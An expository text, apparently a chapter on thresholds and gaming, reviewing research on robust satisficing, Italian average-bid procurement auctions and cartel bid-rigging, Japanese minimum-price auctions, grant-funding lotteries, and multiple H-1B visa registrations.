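In one study in *The Analytics of Robust Satisficing*, Sim, Tang and colleagues (2022) predicted wine prices from weather and age, using 22 vintages to choose a portfolio from five others. The purchase costs were simulated. The maximizer spent its whole budget on the wine with the highest predicted return. In one example, that was the 1962 vintage, which was predicted to return 2.49 and returned 2.17, while the 1959 was predicted to return 1.49 and returned 2.71. With a target of 60 percent of the maximum predicted revenue, robust satisficing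 divided the budget equally among the five wines and earned a return of 2.25.

Across 100 random choices of vintages, aiming for 80 to 100 percent of the predicted maximum gave noticeably better average returns than maximizing. An extended version, which also guards against errors in the estimated price formula, raised the average return by more than 2 percent and cut its standard deviation by 13 percent. The researchers used the test results to identify the setting that produced these gains, so the gains may be overstated.

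They also tested the extended version on prices for a cosmetics company's skin care products. They estimated a demand formula from 3,055 records, treated it as the true demand, and gave each method between 50 and 250 of the records. Average revenue with the extended version was 4.3 percent higher than with maximizing, and the extended version did better in 20 of 25 combinations of product group and sample size. The largest gain was 13.9 percent, with 50 records.

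Sim and colleagues prove that, with a suitable target, robust satisficing gives the same decision as robust optimization, which maximizes the worst outcome within some distance of the estimate. The practical difference is that the manager specifies a target instead of a distance. *Statistical Properties of Robust Satisficing* (2024) notes that a sensible distance is hard to choose, whereas managers often already work with targets.

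The idea can also help when an engineer can take new measurements during the search. *Maximally Robust Satisficing Bayesian Optimization* (2026) tests its method on a function whose highest point lies far from the most robust choice. On a harder function with six variables, the method quickly found good solutions when the threshold was low enough.

### Correcting the estimates or testing the picks

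Shrinking, penalties and robust satisficing require some idea of where or how badly the model might be wrong, while a random draw from the top-scoring designs does not. An engineer who knows how noisy each estimate is should therefore use that knowledge to shrink the estimates before considering a random draw. When the errors come from unexplored regions, the noise estimates may also be wrong. A random draw with limited total selection then at least prevents a rare error from determining the choice every time.

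Better predictions don't always lead to better decisions, however. In the cosmetics study, ridge regression, which shrinks the coefficients of the demand formula towards zero, improved predictions for every product group and sample size but slightly lowered average revenue. A method tuned for accuracy can therefore discard information that the choice depends on, although shrinking coefficients is different from shrinking each option's estimated value.

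Penalizing uncertainty had mixed results in Ma and Zhao's tests. They trained cautious surrogates to predict a number that the true value should exceed about 80 percent of the time. In the 576-option task, one surrogate's measured guarantee failed in 30 percent of selections from pools of 100, while another built the same way caused no problems. As with uncertainty penalties for language model answers, the correction helps only if it is large enough for the options the rule picks.

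Ma and Zhao's remedy is to test those picks. The engineer repeatedly draws a pool of options, uses the surrogate to pick one, and measures it. Ma and Zhao compared guarantees based on 120 measured random options with guarantees based on 120 measured picks, both meant to fail at most 20 percent of the time. The guarantees based on random options failed on up to 99 percent of later picks, while those based on measured picks failed on at most 15 percent.

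Satisficing is most useful here when the threshold applies to real measurements. An engineer who tests random designs needs about 100 tests to find a neural network in the true top 1 percent. Testing only the design that a surrogate model ranked highest among each 100 candidates took about four tests, or about seven when the tests used to train and check the surrogate were spread over 100 successful designs. Proving that a pick was close to the best took far more measurements, an average of 480,555 in the task with 1,152 options to certify that it was no further from the optimum than 5 percent of the range.

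## Do average-bid auctions cure the problems of awarding to the lowest bidder?

Average-bid auctions only partly cure the problems of awarding to the lowest bidder. They award a contract to the bid closest to an average of the bids, so an implausibly low bid can't win. In Italy, they were associated with smaller cost overruns than lowest-bid auctions. But they also raised the price at the award, chose contractors almost at random, and let groups of firms influence the outcome by submitting several bids. The bidders knew the rule and had money at stake, so most of these problems came from strategic manipulation.

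### Why the lowest price misleads

A public authority that wants a road repaired usually announces a reserve price, the most it will pay, and collects sealed bids. In a first-price auction, the lowest bid wins and the authority pays that price. The bid is a proxy for the total cost of the finished work, but a firm can win with a low bid and then ask for more money once work has begun, when replacing the firm would be expensive.

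*Comparing Public Procurement Auctions* (Decarolis, 2018) models this with firms that lose different amounts by defaulting. Suppose a job has an even chance of a problem that adds 20 to its cost. Without the problem, the job would cost Firm A 80 and Firm B 84. Firm A would lose too much by defaulting, so it won't bid below its average cost of 90. Firm B can default for a penalty of 2, so it plans to finish only if the problem doesn't occur, and it breaks even at a bid of 86.

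Firm B wins, although the job would cost it 94 on average. If the authority covers the extra 20 rather than start again, it pays 96 on average for work that A would have done for 90. An honest firm can do similar damage by underestimating its costs, but that is a passive error, whereas Firm B knows what is wrong with its price.

A penalty above 6 would push B's lowest bid above A's. American law takes this approach by requiring performance bonds that cover the whole value of a public contract. Italian guarantees covered only about a fifth of the contract's value. Italy's 1994 procurement reform at first used only first-price auctions, and unreliable contractors systematically bid too low. The government tried requiring larger deposits from firms that won with very low prices, then dropped the requirement and changed the award rule.

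### What Turin saved and lost

By 2000, Italian authorities had to use average-bid auctions for nearly all public works below about €5 million. In January 2003, after a case of collusion became public, the city of Turin switched to first-price auctions, and the County of Turin followed two months later. The central government challenged both decisions in court, which kept other authorities from copying them until 2006.

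*Awarding Price, Contract Performance and Bids Screening* (Decarolis, 2013) uses this difference in timing to compare the change in Turin's contracts with the change over the same years at similar authorities that still had to use average-bid auctions. Firms bid by offering a discount on the reserve price, so a larger discount means a lower price.

| Effect of switching to first-price auctions | City of Turin | County of Turin |
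|---|---|---|
| Winning discount, in % of reserve price | +13 | +8 |
| Cost overrun, in % of reserve price | +6 | about +2 (not significant) |
| Delay, in % of the agreed duration | +28 | about +9 (not significant) |

The city's rounded figures imply that renegotiation consumed 46 percent of the savings, and Decarolis puts the loss at half or more.

The county seems to have done better after the award because it screened bids more carefully. Under the first-price rule, an authority's engineers can reject the lowest bid if they judge that the firm couldn't do the work at that price. They did so in about 10 percent of the first-price auctions. Decarolis measured screening effort by the number of days between opening the bids and awarding the contract, which rose in both places but by almost twice as much in the county.

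Screening takes engineers' time, and firms that expect it bid less aggressively. Decarolis estimates that screening lost a third of the initial savings. Subtracting overruns from discounts leaves a net saving of about 7 percent of the reserve price in the city and 6 percent in the county. So the county didn't clearly save more money by screening, but its projects finished closer to schedule, in exchange for starting later.

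This comparison covers only two authorities, which may have differed in other ways, but later evidence supports part of it. When reforms after 2006 required first-price auctions at authorities that had refused to use them, winning prices fell and screening costs rose significantly.

### How the Italian rule picks a winner

An average-bid auction replaces the engineers' judgement with arithmetic, which appeals to governments worried about corruption. Conley and Decarolis (2016), in *Detecting Bidders Groups in Collusive Auctions*, set out the Italian version:

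1. The authority ranks the discounts from lowest to highest.
2. It sets aside the lowest 10 percent and the highest 10 percent, and averages the rest. Call this average A1.
3. It averages the discounts above A1, still leaving out those it set aside. Call this A2.
4. The highest discount strictly below A2 wins. A lottery breaks ties.

Suppose ten firms offer discounts of 8, 10, 11, 12, 13, 14, 15, 16, 18 and 28 percent. The authority sets aside the 8 and the 28. The average of the other eight, A1, is 13.6. The four discounts above A1 (14, 15, 16 and 18) average 15.75. The firm offering 15 percent wins, and the authority pays 85 percent of the reserve price. A first-price auction would have picked the firm offering 28 percent.

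The cut-off resembles a satisficing threshold, except that it excludes offers for being too good. It also depends on the bids, so anyone who controls several bids can move it.

### Moving the average

Suppose that a group of five firms joins the auction. One of them, the partner, is meant to win and offers 20 percent. The four helpers offer 23, 24, 25 and 26 percent. There are now 15 bids, and the authority rounds 10 percent of that up to two, so it sets aside two bids at each end.

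| Bids | A1 | A2 | Winning discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ten independent firms | 13.6 | 15.75 | 15 |
| The ten and the partner | 14.1 | 16.3 | 16 |
| The ten, the partner and four helpers | 17.4 | 22.0 | 20 (the partner) |

Without the helpers, the partner's bid would have been one of the two highest, and the authority would have set it aside. With them, any discount between 18 and 22.5 percent would have won. The group doesn't need to guess the other bids precisely, because it has raised the threshold into a range where nobody else bids.

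Pulling the average down is harder. If the helpers offered 1, 2, 3 and 4 percent instead, the threshold would fall among the independent bids, and the partner would have to bid between 13 and 13.5 percent to win.

Italian law allows each firm one bid. To submit more, a firm must find allies or set up shill companies, which need different majority shareholders and must meet the financial and technical requirements for bidding. This makes planting bids much more expensive than adding drafts to a chatbot's pool, but a public contract can be worth the expense. One contractor, convicted of rigging 94 auctions, confessed that firms from southern Italy used to arrive in Turin with 20, 30 or 40 bids and set the averages. His group formed in response.

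### What independent firms should do

Decarolis proves that if firms cannot coordinate, the Italian rule has a single equilibrium, in which every firm offers a discount of zero and a lottery picks the winner. Galavotti, Moretti and Valbonesi (2018) explain why in *Sophisticated Bidders in Beauty-Contest Auctions*. If everyone offered the same positive discount, a firm that offered slightly less would be the only one strictly below the threshold and would certainly win. Each firm therefore wants to offer slightly less than the others, until all the discounts reach zero. A firm's own costs hardly affect what it should bid.

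Other versions of the rule have a similar weakness. *Bid Average Methods in Procurement* (Albano, Bianchi and Spagnolo, 2006) analyses a version from Florida in which the bid closest to the average wins. Suppose two of three firms bid 90. If the third bids 87, the average is 89, and the other two are closer to it. The third firm therefore does best by bidding 90 too. The same reasoning applies at any common price up to the reserve price, and all three firms prefer a high one. When they all bid the same price, the most efficient firm wins only a third of the time.

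When the contract instead goes to the bid closest to the average from below, a firm with a large cost advantage wins, and price competition is tougher than in a first-price auction. If no firm has such an advantage, bidders choose their prices at random.

New York State's rule for buying asphalt came closer to ordinary satisficing, because it gave a contract to every firm whose price was good enough. The authority first set aside any bid more than 50 percent above the average, then accepted every remaining bid no more than 10 percent above a revised average. If ten firms agree to bid $90,000 and all do so, they all qualify. If one mistakenly bids $150,000, the rule sets that bid aside, accepts the other nine, and lets the tenth firm cut its price to qualify. Because the cutoff is based on the bids, it rises with them and offers no protection when all the suppliers charge too much.

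Albano and colleagues also doubt that paying a firm more makes it behave better. The price is fixed once the firm signs the contract, so a firm that can extract more money by threatening to stop work gains as much from the threat whether its price was high or low. They recommend surety bonds or, when surprises are likely, contracts that reimburse actual costs.

In Decarolis's model, the opposite holds for firms that default only to escape a loss. At a price of 103, Firm B would finish a troubled job, since it would lose 1 by finishing and 2 by defaulting. The Turin estimates suggest that both arguments are partly right. Overruns were lower under average-bid auctions but must still have been substantial, since they only about doubled after the city switched away from that format.

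### Detecting coordinated bids

In 2008 a Turin court ruled that eight cartels, with 95 member firms, had rigged the city's roadwork auctions. The evidence included confessions and intercepted phone calls. Conley and Decarolis used 276 of those auctions, held between 2000 and 2003, to check two statistical tests for coordination.

The entry test measures whether members of a suspected group enter the same auctions more often than comparable firms do. The comparison firms must resemble the suspects in characteristics that affect entry, such as size and distance from the work, or the test might flag nearby firms that want the same jobs. The bid test measures how far a group's bids move the threshold and compares this with the effect of bids from similar groups. Looking at many auctions helps separate a deliberate pattern from chance.

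The tests detected seven of the eight cartels. The court had penalized the eighth more lightly because its members rarely coordinated their bids. The police found that the cartels did not coordinate with one another, so several groups could be trying to move the same average in different ways.

Conley and Decarolis then applied the tests to 802 average-bid auctions held in northern Italy between 2005 and 2010. No court had identified the cartels in these auctions, so they used shared owners and managers, subcontracts, joint bids and location to find groups of firms that might be coordinating. They conservatively estimated that coordinating groups affected at least 30 percent of the auctions. A positive test in these data is evidence of coordination but does not prove an illegal agreement.

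They argue that the groups probably saved the authorities a lot of money. Winning discounts averaged 13 percent, whereas independent firms in equilibrium would have offered no discount. In the invented example, too, the price falls from 85 to 80 percent of the reserve price when the group wins. Firms outside the groups lose out, because they win less often and at lower prices.

The size of that saving depends on whether independent firms would have offered a zero discount, which Galavotti and colleagues doubt. In average-bid auctions in Valle d'Aosta, a region in north-western Italy, discounts averaged 18 percent, and firms with no apparent links to other bidders also showed the pattern expected from differences in strategic skill. A firm that expects its rivals to offer 10 or 15 percent has no reason to offer zero. If independent firms bid this way, coordination saved less than the comparison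 with equilibrium implies.

### What a near-lottery costs

Average-bid auctions attract many bidders because even an inefficient firm has a chance. In the data for 2005 to 2010, they drew an average of 51 bidders, compared with 7 in first-price auctions. The two kinds may have involved different contracts, so the earlier switch in Turin gives a more reliable comparison. Branzoli and Decarolis (2015), in *Entry and Subcontracting in Public Procurement Auctions*, estimate that the switch removed between 35 and 65 bidders per auction, at least half the usual number. Winning discounts still almost doubled, so the number of bidders is a poor measure of competition.

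After first-price auctions became more common in northern Italy, 774 firms left the market. Of these, 159 belonged to groups that Conley and Decarolis's tests had flagged, and they had characteristics consistent with being shills. Some of the others were probably real firms that couldn't compete on price. The number of shills matters for policy because a government that subsidized weak bidders to keep them in the market would partly be paying for companies that existed only to move the average bid. In 2011, Italy brought back average-bid auctions for all contracts below €5 million, and signs of coordination returned.

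Decarolis used simulations to estimate how much efficiency is lost under the average-bid rule. Because bids in average-bid auctions provide little information about firms' costs, he based the simulations on costs estimated from first-price auctions in the north. He also allowed for more bidders and for collusion. The simulated average-bid auctions failed to select the lowest bidder two-thirds of the time, and the average cost of production was one-sixth higher than in first-price auctions. Decarolis considers this a lower bound on the inefficiency.

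However, the winner doesn't have to do the work itself. Branzoli and Decarolis found that the switch to first-price auctions cut the share of subcontracts by half to two-thirds. The largest subcontract fell from 10 percent of the reserve price to between 1 and 5 percent. They interpret the heavy subcontracting under average bids as a partial remedy, because a firm that wins by luck can pass the job to one that does it more cheaply. The authority still pays the high price, and the lucky firm keeps part of the difference.

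### Adding a lottery to the formula

If firms can predict the threshold, an obvious response is to make it partly random. Valle d'Aosta did this in 2006. Its authority computes A2 as before, then draws a whole number ν from 1 to 9 and sets the threshold at

$$W=\frac{1}{2}\left[A_2+d_{10}+\frac{\nu}{10}\,(d_{A2}-d_{10})\right].$$

Here $d_{10}$ is the lowest discount left after setting aside the bottom 10 percent, and $d_{A2}$ is the highest discount below A2. The lowest discount above W wins, unless it exceeds A2, in which case the highest discount at or below W wins.

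With the ten independent bids from the earlier example, W falls between 13.1 and 15.1. The firm offering 14 percent wins in four of the nine possible draws, and the one offering 15 percent wins in the other five. After the group of five joins, its partner wins in six draws and an independent firm offering 18 percent wins in the other three. The lottery therefore cuts the group's chance of winning from certainty to two in three.

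The group can undo this by bidding more aggressively. If the helpers offer 30, 31, 32 and 33 percent, A2 rises to 27.25 and W lies between 19.6 and 23.2. The partner's 20 percent then wins whatever number is drawn. The random number only determines where W lands within a range set by the bids, and a large enough group can move the whole range. A real group would have to do this without seeing its rivals' bids, and a typical auction in the region had far more than ten bids.

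Galavotti and colleagues studied 232 auctions under the old rule and 28 under the new one. They scored each firm on how close its past bids came to the best target, which was A2 under the old rule and the lowest possible value of W under the new one.

Firms with higher scores bid closer to the target under both rules. A 10 percent higher score was associated with bids about 2 percent closer to the target under the old rule and 4 to 5 percent closer under the new one. Skill learned under the old rule made no detectable difference once the researchers accounted for experience with the new rule. The change therefore made much of what firms had learned useless, but they started learning again. The average number of bidders rose from 53 under the old rule to 83 under the new one.

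The researchers think collusion is less likely under the random rule because a group can't be sure of winning, but they did not test this. Firms with possible partners in the same auction had higher scores on average than firms without them, and the gap was 31 percent under the new rule, compared with 26 percent under the old. The gap could reflect ordinary skill as well as coordination, but there is no sign that connected firms lost their advantage.

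Italy's 2023 procurement code has its own lottery. ANAC, the national anti-corruption authority, quotes the relevant article. It covers contracts that authorities award on price alone, below the European Union's value thresholds and without clear interest from firms abroad. If at least five valid bids arrive, the authority must automatically exclude discounts above a threshold. It can name the formula in the tender documents, or draw one by lot from the compatible formulas when it evaluates the bids. (The same code bars authorities from drawing lots to choose which firms to invite, except in special and justified cases, as the infrastructure ministry confirmed in an opinion, MIT (2024).)

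The code offers three methods. According to ANCE Umbria (2023), a regional builders' association, Method B combines a threshold with a "second price" rule, and Method C uses a reference discount that the authority states in the tender notice. The code's annex, reproduced by Bosetti & Gatti, includes a formula that raises or lowers the threshold depending on whether a certain number is odd or even. The highest remaining discount then wins. The rules are complicated enough that ANAC had to issue a resolution in April 2024 on how Methods A and C differ. *Appalti, Metodo C* (2024), by the national association ANCE, explains the resolution.

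Method A still depends heavily on the bids. Prefettura's *Calcolo della soglia di anomalia procedura call center 2024 2025* (2024) lists discounts of 1, 17.78, 29, 36.27 and 51.11 percent for a call-centre tender. Setting aside the lowest and the highest leaves three bids with an average of 27.68 percent. The threshold was 32.635 percent, the mean of the two bids among those three that were above the average. It excluded the two largest discounts and left 29 percent as the highest remaining offer.

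This is the same arithmetic as A2 in the old rule, so planted bids work the same way. A sixth bid of 50 percent would have raised the threshold to 43.1 and let the 36.27 percent offer win. Drawing the formula by lot helps only if the possible formulas respond differently to such a bid. Method C has an advantage because its reference discount is fixed in advance, so bidders can't move it. There seems to be no published study of whether the draw has reduced coordination.

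### A minimum price set in advance

A minimum price is a simpler way to exclude very low bids. The authority rejects anything below it, and the lowest remaining bid wins. *Collusion in Auctions with Constrained Bids* (Chassang and Ortner, 2019) studies Japanese cities where officials calculated the minimum from engineering estimates with a formal rule, so bidders couldn't shift it. If several firms can do the work for less than the minimum, they all bid the minimum and a lottery picks the winner. Otherwise the firms still compete on price.

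Chassang and Ortner argue that a price floor can lower what the authority pays when firms collude, because it weakens the punishment for breaking the agreement. Suppose four firms with costs of 80 take turns to win at 98. A firm could bid 97 out of turn and earn 17. If the others respond with a price war that drives the price down to 80, the firm loses its quarter share of the cartel's profit of 18 on each later contract, which is 4.5. Over five contracts it loses 22.5, which is more than it gained by cheating.

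With a minimum price of 85, the cheat still earns an average of 1.25 per contract during the price war. It therefore loses only 16.25 over five contracts, less than the 17 it gains by undercutting, so the cartel can no longer hold the price at 98.

This gives a test for collusion. A low minimum price should reduce the bids above it if firms collude, but not if they already compete. Chassang and Ortner collected data on 10,533 public works auctions held between 2007 and 2016 in 14 cities in Ibaraki prefecture. Six of the cities introduced minimum prices, and each was matched with two control cities of similar population and density.

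Among winning bids above 80 percent of the reserve price, the policy lowered the average by about 2.1 percent of the reserve price. The fall was concentrated among firms that won often, which are the most likely to belong to a cartel. More competition from newcomers would have lowered everyone's winning bids, so this pattern favours the collusion explanation.

The saving across all auctions is less certain. The average winning bid fell by 1.5 percent of the reserve price, which is well within what chance could produce. A minimum price also rules out lower bids, so its level matters. In Tsuchiura, the city with the best data, it ranged from 75 to 85 percent of the reserve price. When Chassang and Ortner calibrated their model to that city, the effect on average winning bids ranged from an 11 percent fall to an 11 percent rise, with higher minimum prices producing the rises. They recommend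 setting the minimum at the bottom of the range of past winning bids, where in theory it does no harm if firms compete and can only lower prices if they collude. *Scoring Cartels*, a later paper by Ortner, Chassang and colleagues, lists minimum prices and encouraging new entrants as ways to make collusion harder.

These results come from first-price auctions with about four bidders, where cartels try to keep prices high. An Italian group that coordinates its bids to move the average doesn't rely on the threat of a price war in the same way. The cities introduced minimum prices to stop firms from winning with bids too low to pay for good work, but the study measured only bids, not quality or overruns. A firm can bid just above the minimum and still demand more money later.

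Decarolis recommends dealing with that demand directly, by combining first-price auctions with a central body that screens bids, stricter qualification, performance bonds, attention to firms' past records and higher penalties for default.

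## What do applicants do when a pass mark or a lottery decides?

Applicants who can influence a score push it just over the pass mark, and applicants in a lottery enter as often as the rules allow. Organizers can limit both behaviors. When the United States began counting each foreign worker only once in its lottery for skilled-work visas, registrations for workers who had more than one fell by 88 percent in a year. Researchers have studied grant lotteries more, but nearly all of their work measures fairness, cost and diversity rather than gaming.

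### Pushing a score over the line

Suppose a funder gives a grant to everyone who scores at least 60 out of 100. A grant is worth 110 hours of work to an applicant, and each point of exaggeration takes 20 hours, so nobody will add more than five points. Applicants with honest scores of 55 to 59 will exaggerate just enough to reach 60, while those below 55 or already at 60 or above have no reason to exaggerate. If the funder instead gave a single grant to the highest scorer, even an applicant with an honest score of 79 might exaggerate, for fear that a rival was doing the same.

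A pass mark limits how far anyone inflates a score, but it concentrates the inflated scores at the mark. Suppose the pass mark is 60, ten applicants have each honest score from 50 to 79, and those who scored 55 to 59 inflate their scores to 60. The funder will see nobody between 55 and 59 and 60 people at exactly 60, a pattern economists call bunching. A researcher can estimate from the gap and the cluster how many people inflated their scores, but can't tell which ten of the 60 were honest. Of the 250 applicants who pass, 50 have inflated scores, or 20 percent.

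Drawing lots among those who pass weakens the incentive to exaggerate, because passing gives applicants only a chance of a grant. If half of those who pass get one, passing is worth 55 hours, enough to justify exaggerating by two points. Only the applicants at 58 and 59 inflate their scores, and the inflated share falls to 9 percent.

The funder could also raise the pass mark to 65. Applicants with honest scores of 60 to 64 would then exaggerate enough to pass, and the people who passed would be exactly those whose honest scores were at least 60. But this works only if everyone in that range exaggerates. An applicant with an honest score of 62 who refuses to exaggerate, or doesn't have the time, would now fail.

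Teachers in New York, who graded the state's high school exit exams at their own schools, raised some students' scores to the pass mark. The economists Thomas Dee, Will Dobbie, Brian Jacob and Jonah Rockoff estimated that teachers inflated about 40 percent of the scores near the pass marks. The bunching of scores just above the pass marks disappeared after reforms stopped schools from re-marking near misses and from grading their own students' papers. The pass marks remained, so the manipulation depended on how easily someone with an interest in the result could change a score.

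### Where funders put the draw

Research funders have used lotteries at three different stages. Fang and Casadevall (2016), in *Research Funding*, proposed a lottery among all proposals that reviewers consider worth funding, and the British Academy does this for its small grants. The Swiss National Science Foundation draws lots only to break ties near the funding cutoff. A German foundation for university teaching holds the lottery first, and only the winners write full proposals.

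Each version rewards a different kind of manipulation. The table assumes 100 applicants and 20 grants.

| Rule | An applicant's chance | Where manipulation pays |
|---|---|---|
| Rank all 100 and fund the top 20 | 100% in the top 20, otherwise 0% | At place 20 |
| Draw among the 40 fundable proposals | 50% for each of the 40 | At the pass mark, but nowhere above it |
| Fund the top 10, then draw 10 of the next 20 | 100%, 50% or 0% | At both lines |
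| Draw 40 applicants, then fund the best 20 of their proposals | 40% in the draw, then by rank | By entering twice, which raises the chance in the draw to about 64%, and then at place 20 |

The case for drawing lots only near the budget line is that reviewers can recognize the best and worst proposals but not rank those in between. Davies and Ingram, in *Sceptics and champions*, quote a review of the evidence to this effect and describe a trial at the University of Leeds. Pairs of reviewers answered six yes-or-no questions about each proposal. Six of the 26 new proposals got six yeses and received funding outright. Another six got five yeses and entered a draw for the one remaining grant, so a single "no" reduced their chance of funding from certainty to one in six.

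With so few proposals, reviewers have as much opportunity to game the rule as applicants do. One Leeds reviewer knew that sending more proposals to the draw reduced each one's chance of winning, but said this changed nothing in the end. A reviewer who wanted a particular proposal to win would have a reason to fail its competitors. The trial collected participants' opinions and did not test for gaming by reviewers or applicants. Of the 12 applicants who replied, seven said the draw had not affected their decision to apply, and three said it had put them off.

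### What the grant studies measured

The Volkswagen Foundation, a private German funder, made the most direct comparison between judgement and chance. Its Experiment! programme offered up to €120,000 for risky research ideas. Knoke reports in *Everyone is equal in the lottery drum* that staff cut each round's applications to a shortlist of 80 to 120, and a jury picked the best 15 to 20. From 2017 the foundation also put every eligible proposal, including the jury's choices, into a lottery drum and drew the same number again.

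Sixty percent of projects led to publications in both groups. DORA's *Insights on Partial Randomization in Research Funding*, a summary of a talk by the programme's director, describes similar results for patents and careers. This suggests that the jury's finer ranking added little once it had removed the unfundable proposals, so the draw gave up little quality. But the comparison can't rule out a moderate difference, because if each group had 60 projects, chance alone could produce a gap of up to about 18 percentage points. Whether a project published anything is also a crude measure of its worth.

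Women's share of the grants rose from one in six to one in four. Knoke attributes this to career stage, because early-career researchers gained most from the draw and more of them are women. None of these results concerns gaming, and a winner who had exaggerated just enough to enter the draw would be counted like any other.

The British Academy's experience shows that a draw can change who applies. *Did the switch to using partial randomisation at The British Academy* (Thomas, Barnett and Emond, 2025) compares the academy's small grants with two of its fellowship schemes before and after its trial of the draw began in 2022. About 500 more people applied for small grants each year. Numbers rose in every demographic group analysed, and disproportionately among Asian and British Asian applicants. Davies and Ingram report that after two rounds, applications were up 32 percent and the ethnic minority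 share of successful candidates had risen from 18 to 27 percent.

More applicants could mean that the draw encouraged good researchers who had expected reviewers to overlook them, or that it attracted people with weak proposals who hoped to barely meet the pass mark. Comparing the share of proposals that passed before and after the change would help to distinguish these explanations. Thomas and colleagues studied the applicants' characteristics, not the honesty of their applications.

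### Drawing before anyone writes a proposal

*Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation* (Luebber, Krach and colleagues, 2025) covers three years of Freiraum, a programme that funds new ideas for university teaching. The German foundation that runs it holds a lottery before peer review. In 2024, 6,033 people submitted a summary of up to 1,500 characters. The foundation drew 500 of them at random, received 461 full proposals, and funded 152 after peer review. Times Higher Education reported on the study in December 2025 in *Adding lottery to funding process ‘improves women’s success rates’*.

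Women made up about 45 percent of applicants and 47 percent of grant winners in the two lottery years, compared with 41 and 38 percent in 2022. The increase among winners is statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level only because the researchers used a one-sided test, which can detect an increase but not a decrease.

In 2022, the comparison year, the foundation accepted the first 600 proposals to arrive and then closed its website. This stop-at-first rule for entry favours anyone who can write a proposal quickly. Some of the gain for women may have come from dropping it, in which case almost any rule that didn't reward speed would have produced that part of the gain.

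Luebber and colleagues estimate that the 2024 round cost applicants, reviewers and staff €4.2 million in working time, 68 percent less than the €13.1 million for a conventional competition. The second figure is hypothetical and depends on a survey, answered by about 16 percent of applicants, about what they would have done without a lottery. The 2024 round almost certainly cost less, however, since applicants spent about 39 hours on a full proposal and six on the short summary, and their collaborators spent many more.

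The researchers could not assess the proposals' quality because the foundation did not let them read the full texts. Reviewers rated the quality as roughly what they had expected, but they saw only proposals written after the draw. A draw before review also gives a brilliant idea the same chance as a poor one. Luebber replied in Times Higher Education that there is hardly any evidence that other systems are better at finding brilliant ideas.

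The study contains a little evidence of gaming, although it was not designed to measure it. Before each draw, the foundation removed identical or very similar summaries from the same working group. In 2024 it excluded 241 entries, or 4 percent, on formal grounds. Even if all of these were duplicates, the share would be small, but the check can't catch thoroughly reworded duplicates.

Colleagues had a considerable incentive to submit the same idea in different words. Each valid entry had about a 9 percent chance in the draw, so five colleagues who did this would have had a 36 percent chance that at least one of them could write the idea up in full. Where applicable, the foundation also checked that a full proposal matched its summary, which makes it harder for a winner to use the place for another project.

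The best hint that a draw reduces exaggeration comes from the Austrian Science Fund's 1000 Ideas programme, where a jury identifies the fundable proposals and a draw then decides among them. Vingre's *Funding high-risk research* describes interviews in which researchers said they felt freer to propose speculative ideas there than in ordinary competitions, where they tried to make projects look safer on paper. But the programme also asks for risky research and tells applicants that failure is acceptable, so the draw may not be the cause.

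The Austrian evaluation also found that the draw weakened the link between funding and applicants' past citations, and that the results of funded projects varied more than in conventional programmes. Past citations are a proxy for the promise of a new idea, so relying on them less gives researchers less reason to chase them. The evaluation did not examine whether researchers chased citations less as a result.

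### One worker, many lottery tickets

The clearest figures on multiple entries in a lottery come from the US H-1B visa program, which lets employers temporarily hire foreign workers for jobs that require specialized knowledge and a degree. Congress allows 65,000 new visas a year, plus 20,000 for people with advanced degrees from American universities. Since 2020, employers have had to register each worker they want to hire. US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS) then holds a draw, and employers may file a full application, called a petition, only for the workers selected.

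Through the draw for fiscal year 2024, USCIS selected registrations rather than people. An employer could register a worker only once, but several employers could register the same worker. Someone who wanted more entries therefore needed cooperating companies, much as Italian contractors needed shill firms to submit extra bids. A registration cost $10 and required only basic information, so entries were far cheaper than in Italy.

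The figures below come from USCIS's *H-1B Electronic Registration Process* (2026), with the last column calculated from them. They count only eligible registrations.

| Fiscal year | Eligible registrations | For people with one registration | For people with several | Share for people with several |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 269,424 | 241,299 | 28,125 | 10% |
| 2022 | 301,447 | 211,304 | 90,143 | 30% |
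| 2023 | 474,421 | 309,241 | 165,180 | 35% |
| 2024 | 758,994 | 350,103 | 408,891 | 54% |
| 2025 (one entry per person) | 470,342 | 423,028 | 47,314 | 10% |
| 2026 | 343,981 | 336,153 | 7,828 | 2% |

In the 2024 draw, USCIS selected about a quarter of all registrations. If every registration was equally likely to be selected, a worker with one registration had about a 25 percent chance, and a worker with four had about a 68 percent chance. The extra registrations reduced the chances of workers with honest employers.

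*USCIS Receives Record Number of H-1B Registrations*, an article from the human resources association SHRM, probably overstates the collusion when it reports that several dozen small technology companies colluded to enter the same 96,000 workers 408,891 times. About 446,000 people were in the draw, and 350,000 of them had one registration, so the 96,000 are all the people with more than one. Some of them must have had two real job offers.

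Since the 2025 draw, each person has had one entry, however many employers register them. If the person wins, all of those employers may file a petition. DHS's *Improving the H-1B Registration Selection Process and Program Integrity* (2024), the rule that made the change, also requires a valid passport or travel document for each worker and forbids registering anyone under more than one. Otherwise, a worker with two passports could have been entered twice.

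The effect was immediate. According to *USCIS Updates for the Fiscal Year 2025 H-1B Cap Registration Process*, the number of people in the draw barely changed, from about 446,000 to 442,000, while the average number of registrations per person fell from 1.70 to 1.06. Almost all the registrations that disappeared were therefore extra entries for people who were still in the draw. This is unusually direct evidence that a rule change stopped this form of manipulation.

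USCIS partly credits its fraud investigations, which led it to deny and revoke petitions and refer cases for prosecution. Investigations may well have deterred some employers, but the new rule removed the benefit even for those who expected to escape detection. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which oversees USCIS, had also proposed banning related companies from registering the same worker. DHS left the ban out of the 2024 rule and noted that such registrations should no longer improve anyone's chances.

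Multiple registrations fell again in the 2026 draw, when the fee rose to $215. By then a second registration was useful only to a worker who wanted a choice of employers. Under the old rule, the higher fee would probably not have stopped the gaming. Three extra registrations would have raised a worker's chance of selection from 25 to 68 percent for $645, a small amount compared with pay of tens of thousands of dollars a year.

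### More tickets for higher pay

The draw for fiscal year 2027, held in March 2026, gave some workers more entries than others, depending on their salary. DHS's *Weighted Selection Process for Registrants and Petitioners* (2025) uses the government's wage statistics, which divide the pay for each occupation in each area into four levels. A worker enters the draw once at level I, twice at level II, three times at level III and four times at level IV. As in soft best-of-N, the chance of selection rises with the score, but here it rises in steps.

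Each higher wage level gives employers a reason to raise an offer enough to reach it. Suppose level II for a certain job starts at $90,000 and level III at $110,000. An employer who meant to offer $106,000 can get a third ticket by adding $4,000, whereas one who meant to offer $92,000 would have to add $18,000. Raises should therefore be most common when the planned offer is just below a threshold, and the salaries actually offered should bunch just above it.

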